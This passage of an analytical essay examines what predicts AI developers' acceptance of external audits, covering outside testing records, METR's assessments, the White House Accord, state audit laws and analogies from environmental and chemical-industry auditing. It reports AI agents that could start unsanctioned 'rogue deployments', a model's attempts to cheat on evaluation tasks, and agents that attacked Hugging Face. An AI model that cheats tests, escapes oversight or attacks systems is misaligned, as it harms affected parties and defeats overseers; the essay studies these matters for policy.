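Past acceptance of audits can predict future acceptance simply because some companies are more willing to be audited than others. Suppose 50 open companies each have an 80% chance of accepting any audit, 50 wary ones each have a 20% chance, and being audited doesn't change these chances. In the first year, about 40 open companies and 10 wary ones accept. In the second year, about 34 of those 50 accept again (68%), compared with 16 of the 50 that refused the first time (32%). Companies that accepted the first audit are more than twice as likely to accept the second, so a forecaster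 would be right to use past acceptance. But a funder who paid wary companies to have a first audit would not make them any more willing to have a second.

To separate the explanations, researchers need companies that accepted a first check for reasons unrelated to their openness. Toshi Arimura, Nicole Darnall and Hajime Katayama came close to this in 2011, using a survey of Japanese manufacturing facilities. Some local governments had encouraged facilities to adopt environmental management systems, and the researchers used this encouragement to account for the possibility that greener facilities were more likely to seek certification. They estimated that ISO 14001 certification made facilities 40% more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance and 50% more likely to require suppliers to adopt specific environmental practices.

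This suggests that certification itself has some effect, provided that the government programmes changed how facilities treated suppliers only through certification. However, the outcome measured was whether facilities made a demand on their suppliers, not whether they had another inspection themselves.

A company can be certified without using what it learns. *Does symbolism benefit environmental and business performance* (Ferrón Vilchez, 2016) found real environmental and business improvements only among ISO 14001 adopters that monitored a wide range of their harmful effects. A forecaster predicting whether an AI developer will use audit findings should therefore ask what the developer did after earlier tests, not just count them.

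### Outside testing before autumn 2026

AI developers had several years of practice with outside testers before the embedded agreements. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, it named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. These testers received early versions as well as release candidates. But according to Apollo Research, outside testers until recently often saw only the final version, shortly before release.

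The most recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026 and examines one leading model from each of nine developers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Access reported | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, including the model's full reasoning | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
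| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, the UK and US institutes, and others | Versions without safety training or filters; at most three weeks | Results from before release need OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off; at most three weeks | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | A version without safety training or filters | Not specified |
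| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | None | None |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | No public mention | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of this work was model evaluation, not auditing. The index also covered a practice closer to an audit, in which independent experts check whether a developer ran its own tests properly and interpreted them fairly, but found no mention of it for any of the nine models. This finding covers only those models, not everything their developers had done. METR, for example, had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports.

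Timing matters as well as access. OpenAI's outside tests finished after staff had begun using the model widely within the company, whereas Meta's finished before. A test that finishes after internal use begins cannot prevent harm that the model causes in the meantime.

A developer's record can also change within months. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta had no recorded outside testing for Llama 4. Z.ai reported working with a Chinese government research academy on its GLM-4.6 model, but commissioned no outside tests for its next model in the index. xAI also appears to have moved backwards. It first described unnamed testers with more than five weeks of access, then later gave no details. However, xAI answered the institute's earlier survey and not the later one, so its disclosure may have changed more than its practice. A forecaster should therefore check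 how the evidence was gathered before treating missing information as a refusal of outside testing.

### METR's assessments in early 2026

METR's risk assessment in February and March 2026 went beyond testing finished models to examine how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used and monitored their most capable AI agents internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment highly resistant to shutdown.

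The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and avoided encouraging comparisons between them. METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices.

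Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. The report therefore shows which companies stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether others joined and left. A study that used the list of participants to measure past openness would have no reliable record of refusals.

METR had a longer history with Anthropic. Anthropic says METR carried out several reviews of its risk reports in the year before October 2026. An Anthropic employee had also started a project in which a METR researcher worked inside the company to look for weaknesses. The two organisations therefore already knew something about each other's methods and demands when they made the October agreement.

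METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge its conclusions. It also says OpenAI's review did not change those conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

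OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. It also updated some of the answers it had given for the earlier risk assessment. Updating answers should take less work than writing them for the first time, so this is a small piece of evidence that practice makes the next assessment easier. But OpenAI did not relax its terms. In the spring it had accepted a public report it could not veto, and in June it required approval of a report.

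The results also show why a developer needs people who understand evaluations. METR estimated the length of software task the model had a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, but more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Someone who read only one of these numbers could badly misjudge the model. METR did not consider any of its estimates reliable.

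### Were the most practised developers first?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two developers to announce embedded agreements, both had substantial experience with outside testers. So did Google and Meta, which had announced no such agreements by 3 December. Of the nine developers in the 2026 index, two of the four with named testers had signed, and none of the other five had publicly done so. If two of the nine had signed at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that both had named testers. The pattern is consistent with prior practice being a useful predictor, but chance could easily have produced it, and private agreements could change the count.

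The amount of outside testing was a poor predictor of how much access a developer would allow. Meta named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark and Anthropic named only one for Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic accepted the deepest embedded access. How closely earlier work resembled an audit may have been a better predictor. METR had already examined Anthropic's internal risk assessments and worked inside the company, whereas many of Meta's testers examined a model. This is consistent with experience making similar work easier, although Anthropic may have been more open all along.

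Companies' choice of assessors gives mixed evidence that prior testing leads to embedded agreements. METR and Apollo had tested OpenAI's models before signing theirs, but the index does not list Transluce or Goodfire as testers of GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The known connection between those two companies was commercial. Amazon is another exception, because it has no publicly known agreement even though METR lists it among the companies that had helped to pilot risk assessments.

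### What happened to the 2023 White House commitments

Developers' earlier promises provide another way to test whether their record predicts their conduct. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 76% of the time, and then discussed the rest.

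The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers doubt that the extra two months explain this difference, because both groups had more than 15 months to act. They suggest that the earlier signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments, in which case signing early would indicate practices that these companies already shared.

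The scores varied greatly between commitments:

- Watermarking and other ways to trace AI-generated content averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models received credit automatically. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%.
- Rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, and half the companies scored zero.
- Protecting model weights from theft was lowest. The paper gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it describes imply the lower one. Eleven companies scored zero.

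Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government. They shared it through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as among the first to make such agreements. Almost two years after the scoring ended, the same two companies were the first to announce embedded assessments. This match is striking, but there were 30 indicators to choose from, and nobody appears to have picked this one as a predictor in advance.

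A company with a low score may have kept its promises, because the companies had not agreed to publish evidence for most of the commitments and Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything kept private. The researchers also did not compare each company with its own conduct before 2023, so a high score does not prove that the promise caused the practice. MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signatories for evidence in 2024 and received six replies. It too found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information.

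The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. These four developers also have the strongest records of outside testing, so accepting outside testers does not guarantee that a company will keep its other safety promises.

### Preparing for an audit or replacing it

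An internal audit function could help a developer with each of the four steps from an audit finding to a fix. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's risk controls work. They report to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that such a team could find weak risk management, give the board a more accurate picture and act as a contact for outside assessors.

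For example, internal auditors might choose ten past release decisions and ask for the evidence behind each. If three have no test records, the company can improve its record-keeping before the external audit. Afterwards, the same team could assign every finding to a named person, check the fix and tell the board about missed deadlines. This would help most when a finding affects several departments and none of them wants responsibility for it.

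An internal audit team needs enough authority to get faults fixed. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear whether anybody inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. A team that can only advise may find the same fault year after year, although neither arrangement proves that internal audit would fail.

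The argument against relying on internal audit is that a developer may use it to justify refusing external audits. The company could tell customers that an independent team already checks its work, even though that team's members depend on the company for their salaries and careers. Internal auditors could also find embarrassing problems early and give managers time to narrow the scope of an external audit.

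Research on financial audits is mixed on whether internal auditing reduces the need for external auditing. William Felix, Audrey Gramling and Mario Maletta found in 2001 that large American companies paid lower external audit fees when their internal auditors contributed more to the work. This suggests that internal work can replace part of an external audit. But Jenny Goodwin-Stewart and Pamela Kent found in 2006 that Australian listed companies paid higher external audit fees when they used internal audit more, which may be because companies that care about scrutiny buy more of both.

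Neither study shows what happens when a company can refuse an external audit, because listed companies generally must have one. Most AI developers can still refuse, so the risk of substitution is probably greater for them.

The White House Accord will soon provide some evidence on whether internal teams replace external audits or prepare companies for them. Its signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA. If a developer forms the team on time but keeps postponing the auditor, it may be using the team as a replacement for external audits. If it gives the auditor the team's files and lets the two speak without managers present, the team is more likely to be preparing the company for outside scrutiny.

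## How outside pressure changes who adopts

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have different leaders, staff and histories with outside testers, but in December 2026 they all agreed to the same deadline for hiring an external auditor. Leadership, readiness and prior practice cannot easily explain why all six made this commitment together. Alternatively, companies may accept audits when laws, accidents, customers, investors or competitors make it too hard to refuse, whatever their own people think.

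### The case for pressure

Pressure could also explain the internal features that seem to predict adoption. An executive who praises audits a few weeks after an accident may be responding to the accident. Staff may say in a survey that they are committed to an audit because a large customer has asked for one. A company may have a long record with outside testers because regulators have watched it for years. If so, a forecaster who knew how much pressure each company faced would learn little more from studying its leaders, staff or record.

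Suppose ten developers each have a different willingness score from 1 to 10, and each accepts an audit if its score and the pressure on it add up to at least 11. At a pressure of 1, only the most willing developer accepts. At 5, the five most willing accept, and a forecaster who knew the scores would predict every decision correctly. At 10, all ten accept, and the scores no longer help predict who will. Internal features such as willingness are therefore most useful for prediction when pressure is moderate. A general rise in pressure can explain why more developers accept audits than a year ago but not, by itself, why one accepts and another refuses.

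In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker examined how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted the rules quickly where their state required them. Elsewhere, a city's own characteristics helped predict early adoption, but they lost their predictive power once most people saw the rules as the proper way to run a city. If AI audits spread in the same way, developers' internal features will predict adoption best while few developers have audit agreements.

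### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) describes three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercion comes from governments, large customers and others a company depends on, and from society's expectations. Imitation happens when managers are unsure what to do and copy an organisation that seems successful. Professional norms spread through people who have similar training, belong to the same networks and move between employers.

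AI developers face coercion, imitation and professional norms. A law that fines a company for avoiding an audit is coercion. Altman promised embedded evaluators soon after Amodei did, which looks like imitation, although the same events could have prompted both promises. Professional norms can spread easily because the field is small. NPR reports that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and that METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies. Such contact may persuade a developer's engineers that audits are part of good practice, but it may also make assessors reluctant to criticise friends.

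The three kinds of pressure should produce different patterns of adoption. Coerced companies, unlike those outside the law's scope, will tend to sign just before a deadline. Imitators will sign after a prominent rival and may copy its terms or choose the same assessor. If norms matter most, adoption should be highest where many staff have worked with evaluators. DiMaggio and Powell warned that the kinds often mix in practice, and the Accord is an example. The president brought the executives together, competitors signed the same document, and according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* they also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

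### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. Every member had to take part, but in the programme's early years the association did not penalise members that ignored the codes or require outside checks.

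King and Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Larger companies and those with dirtier operations were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

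The programme was therefore widely adopted but did not reduce pollution as promised. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that plants in the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. But in a companion study, they found that participation reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Companies may have worked hardest on the kind of failure that had caused the scandal. None of these studies measures audit quality, because the programme did not yet depend on outside auditors.

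### When companies police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under this policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, so pressure helped to predict adoption.

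Their next study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined which facilities did what they had promised. It covered American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

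The findings on surveillance and threats concern different situations, so they need not conflict. A factory that expects an inspector every year has a lasting reason to keep its promise to police itself, while one that made the promise to avoid a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Inspections in the study were not assigned at random, and regulators probably choose which factories to inspect partly based on their behaviour. The study also provides no evidence about the quality of external audits, because the facilities were checking themselves.

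A 2006 study by Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor found that Chinese firms certified to the quality standard ISO 9000 followed it more fully when their customers monitored them. If AI developers respond the same way, a large customer that asks to see an auditor's findings every year will have more effect than one that only asks whether an audit took place.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required its more polluting factories to have annual environmental audits. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system that gave each factory a randomly chosen auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee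 from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but technicians who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut theirs the most.

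This is the strongest evidence on audit quality, because factories were assigned to the new system at random. It shows that an audit's terms can affect both what the auditor reports and what the factory does next. But the researchers introduced several new rules together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Every factory in the experiment already had to have an audit, so the results also don't explain why an organisation would agree to one. Smoke is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so a second team checking an AI auditor's work might struggle to establish who was right.

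*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. The largest companies would each pay about $10 million to $50 million. Because developers could not choose their own assessor, those that most need a strict one would have a reason to stay out if the fund were voluntary.

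### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a legal duty can produce few visible audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that tell applicants about the tools. The students found 18 audit reports, from 4.6% of the employers, and 13 notices.

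The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer without a posted report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The study therefore shows that few employers visibly adopted audits, but not how many were required to. It did not test whether the 18 audits were accurate.

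New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on enforcement of the city's audit law in December 2025. The city agency responsible for it had received only two complaints about the tools in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about the law failed to reach the right place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A forecaster should ask who decides whether a company falls under an audit law, and whether anyone checks.

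### The rules that AI developers face

Four sets of rules put pressure on AI developers to accept outside checks, but only one requires an external audit.

| Rules | Who they cover | What outsiders do | Starting date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Audit compliance and internal controls every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
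| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Register and meet standards; developers have no duty to hire them | Registration from 1 January 2029, though an order brings some deadlines forward | None for a developer without an audit |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Evaluate the riskiest models, with exceptions | Published in July 2025; EU enforcement powers from August 2026 | None for refusing to sign; fines for breaking the AI Act itself |
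| White House Accord | Six signatories | Audit or evaluate controls | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Auditors check whether the developer has complied, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements. They may see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The act does not require auditors to test any model, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it, which would be another form of means–ends decoupling.

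The act bars financial ties between the auditor and the developer, and payments that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient. The fines are also small relative to these developers' revenue. A first violation could cost a developer with $500 million in revenue at most 0.2% of it, although the embarrassment of a public case might matter more.

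Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill in May (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*), two months before the Hugging Face breach. Their support could reflect willingness to be audited, but they also had a commercial reason. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes industry lobbyists urging states to pass similar laws that would together form a national standard. TechNet, a group of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement because no national standards existed for judging AI safety. A coalition of start-ups objected to the cost, although the revenue threshold would exempt most of them.

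*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The law may therefore encourage audits before 2028, but the prospect of a federal override weakens that effect, since the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. The law also lets a company comply by following equivalent federal rules, if those rules require independent audits. The Accord would probably not qualify because it is voluntary.

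Neither of the two AI laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September requires a developer to have an audit, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 makes auditors register and forbids them to check their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state approves especially qualified auditors. An audit may reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to want one. Newsom's order of 18 September also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies. Another law from the same month, SB 1119, does require independent child safety audits for companies that run companion chatbots,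 according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation without requiring it. Companies may sign a separate code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and Koivula and Tlaie write that this code sets out when independent assessment is required. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. A company could keep this promise without having a full audit, because the promise covers only evaluation.

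Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies on the European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can show compliance another way. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

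The White House Accord has become more specific since October. At first, it described four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. It did not name auditors or specify what they should test. On 3 December the companies agreed to announce, by the end of the month, a process for stopping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA reports that they promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

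The Accord still has no penalties and no agency supervising it, so it resembles Responsible Care in its early years, when an industry under public pressure made a joint promise and nobody punished companies that broke it. The federal government could become stricter. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a federal "Super Intelligence Force" that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February.

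### From the Hugging Face breach to California's lawsuit

The pledges and agreements of autumn 2026 came soon after the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. ITPro reports that the news led to a wave of admissions of similar failures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
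|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish accounts of the attack |
| 9 September | California's governor signs the auditor laws |
| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and Altman soon does the same |
| Mid-September | Anthropic names Accenture as its first embedded evaluator |
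| During September | California's attorney general announces an investigation of the breach |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| During October | The attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI, and OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |

California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

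According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

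If the figures are right, they show why outsiders might want an auditor to check a company's own count of incidents. They also give OpenAI a reason to want an audit, because a judge or customer would find an independent report more convincing than OpenAI's own statements.

### Why the timing cannot settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, but both promised embedded evaluators only after the breach, and both had agreements within about four months of it. This is what the pressure explanation predicts. OpenAI also linked its programme to the Accord. ITPro treats that as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, but OpenAI said only that the assessments support its commitments, which it could also have said about something it had already planned.

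The lawsuit itself is a weak explanation for OpenAI's agreements. OpenAI announced them on the day California sued, but it had already said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts. The investigation and subpoena could still have influenced the company earlier, because it could see that a lawsuit was possible. OpenAI may also have timed the announcement in response to the suit, even if it had decided to hire assessors for other reasons.

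Anthropic had moved towards audits before the breach. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the company's risk reports from October 2025 onwards and a test of its agent monitoring in March 2026. The breach may have sped up an agreement that Anthropic would have made anyway, but nobody can observe what the company would have done that autumn without it.

Other things changed between July and November. Amodei's pledge was part of a wider argument about how quickly AI was improving, which did not depend on one accident. The assessor METR also announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should have made it easier to place staff inside a developer. If a lack of money or staff had been holding assessors back, agreements might have followed without any new pressure on developers.

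Investors may have pushed AI companies both to accept external audits and to restrict them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes the companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible share sales. Buyers may want proof that a company controls its models, but much of the shares' value depends on trade secrets. To protect those secrets, the companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded assessors and barring assessors from working at two developers at once.

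Historical examples are a biased guide to how often accidents lead to inspection. Koivula and Tlaie write that a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an inspection association, which grew into the TÜV system that now checks cars and medical devices. The Bhopal disaster led to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. But searching for the origins of inspection turns up the accidents that led to it and misses the many that changed nothing. To estimate the effect of accidents, researchers would have to start with a list of accidents and count how many led to audits.

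### Different responses to similar pressure

Outside pressure alone does not explain which companies adopt audits first or how much scrutiny they accept. Of the first two adopters, OpenAI was under more pressure, because its agents had attacked another company and California was investigating OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reached an agreement first and gave its assessor more access. In mid-October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* noted that OpenAI had not yet presented its plan.

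This comparison favours internal features, but heavier legal pressure could explain OpenAI's slower and narrower agreements. Such pressure may make a company want an audit while making its lawyers afraid of what the auditors will write. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats raises a similar concern about whether OpenAI will act on what its assessors report, although that finding comes from factories that policed themselves.

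Google and Meta are better comparisons because they signed the same Accord as Anthropic and OpenAI, and all four had taken part in METR's risk assessment in the spring. But neither Google nor Meta had announced an embedded agreement by early December. Meta had also had an incident, according to an ITPro headline that attributes incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to mistakes by Irregular, an outside testing firm. So an incident, a history of outside testing and a signature on the Accord were not enough for Meta to announce an agreement within the same few months.

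Google and Meta face the same AI Act and the same regulator, but Google signed the European code and Meta refused. Something other than the law must explain the difference, such as Meta's leaders, its legal strategy or its practice of releasing some models for anyone to download. Signing the code does not reliably predict an embedded agreement. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed it, and none had announced such an agreement by early December.

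These companies also face different amounts of pressure. A widely reported breach hurts the company responsible more than it hurts its rivals, and a company that earns most of its money from advertising has less to fear from nervous AI buyers than one that sells little besides AI. Some apparent differences in attitude may therefore come from differences in pressure. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording each developer's incidents, the investigations it faces, its dependence on cautious customers and the laws that cover it before comparing leaders or readiness.

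Developers would still differ under stronger laws. When the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028, internal features may no longer predict which covered developers have an audit. But each developer will still choose its auditor, write the safety plan the auditor checks and propose redactions to the report. Leaders who want to find problems can hire a demanding auditor, while others can meet the same legal duty with a lenient one.

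## Assessing readiness before paying for a safety programme

An audit needs incident logs and spare engineering time, which a law requiring audits cannot supply. A government or charity might offer to pay for these, but it would first want to know whether the developer could use the money. A grant for hosting auditors achieves little if nobody has kept records for them to read, or if managers plan to ignore the report.

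A funder can use a readiness assessment to reject weak applicants, to rank applicants when money is short, or to decide what help each recipient needs. To reject applicants, the funder needs a pass mark and some reason to think that organisations above it will do better than those below. Ranking requires only that higher scorers tend to do better. To plan help, the funder needs to know each recipient's specific weaknesses, which a total score would not show.

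### The R=MC² model

Scaccia, Cook and colleagues (2015) proposed the R=MC² model in *A Practical Implementation Science Heuristic for Organizational Readiness*, mainly for deciding what help to give organisations. R is readiness, M is motivation, and the two Cs are an organisation's general capacity and its capacity for the particular change. The right-hand column applies the model to audits, which the paper does not discuss.

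| Component | What it covers | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whether the change seems better than current practice, fits the organisation's values, looks manageable, can start with a trial, has visible results and ranks above other demands | Managers expect an audit to find real faults and would delay other work for it |
| General capacity | Culture, working climate, openness to change, use of resources, leadership, everyday processes and staff skills | Departments cooperate, and staff turnover is low |
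| Capacity for the particular change | The necessary knowledge and skills, an influential champion, management support and useful relationships with outside organisations | Engineers can give auditors secure access, and a senior manager will settle disputes over documents |

Scaccia and colleagues think the components of readiness interact, so an organisation that almost entirely lacks one is not ready, however strong it is on the others. *Using Implementation Mapping to Build Organizational Readiness* therefore expresses readiness as their product. Suppose one developer scores 0.9 for motivation, 0.9 for general capacity and 0.1 for its capacity to host an audit, while another scores 0.6 on all three. The first has the higher average (0.63 against 0.60) but the lower product (0.08 against 0.22). A funder who ranked them by average would choose the developer that is probably less able to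 host an audit.

The multiplication is a hypothesis, and it makes sense only if a score of zero means the organisation has none of the component. Many questionnaires run from 1 to 7, so they have no zero. A funder could apply the same idea more simply by looking at each applicant's lowest score before its average.

Scaccia and colleagues illustrate the model with three pseudonymous American organisations that were considering "peer specialists", people in recovery from addiction or mental illness who support others. One, Stillwater, was strong on all three of the model's components and already employed about ten peer specialists. It mostly needed help sustaining and evaluating the programme. Another, Serenity, had fewer than ten employees to cover four rural counties. Its staff were keen but had little money and no clear idea how to pay for training, so it would first need advice on raising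 funds.

Second Chances had stable leaders, good facilities and an endowment. It had hired three peer specialists but failed to fit them into its daily work, and one left after a month. Staff rarely saw the other two and had little interest in hiring more. A funder who looked only at finances would have thought Second Chances a better prospect than Serenity. That funder could make the same mistake with a rich AI developer that does not want an audit.

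The paper argues against dividing organisations into "ready" and "not ready". Researchers often have no evidence for where to draw the line, and a failing grade does not show what an organisation would have to change. The division also steers money away from the organisations that most need help, on the doubtful assumption that help would be wasted on them. But the paper accepts that a cut-off may be useful when money is limited.

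The model leaves out laws, politics and the availability of funding because organisations do not control them directly. This is reasonable for planning help but a problem for predicting audits, since outside pressure may determine who accepts one. The paper does discuss legal mandates, which can increase motivation without adding capacity. The Illinois audit law may have this effect, giving developers a strong reason to have good records by 2028 but no help in creating them.

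### From questionnaire to action in Wisconsin

Livet, Yannayon and colleagues (2020), in *Ready, set, go!*, describe a full use of R=MC². A donor had paid for an 18-month programme to help clinics and pharmacies in Wisconsin improve how patients use their medicines. Nine sites joined through an open invitation, and one dropped out when its priorities changed. The readiness work took nine months:

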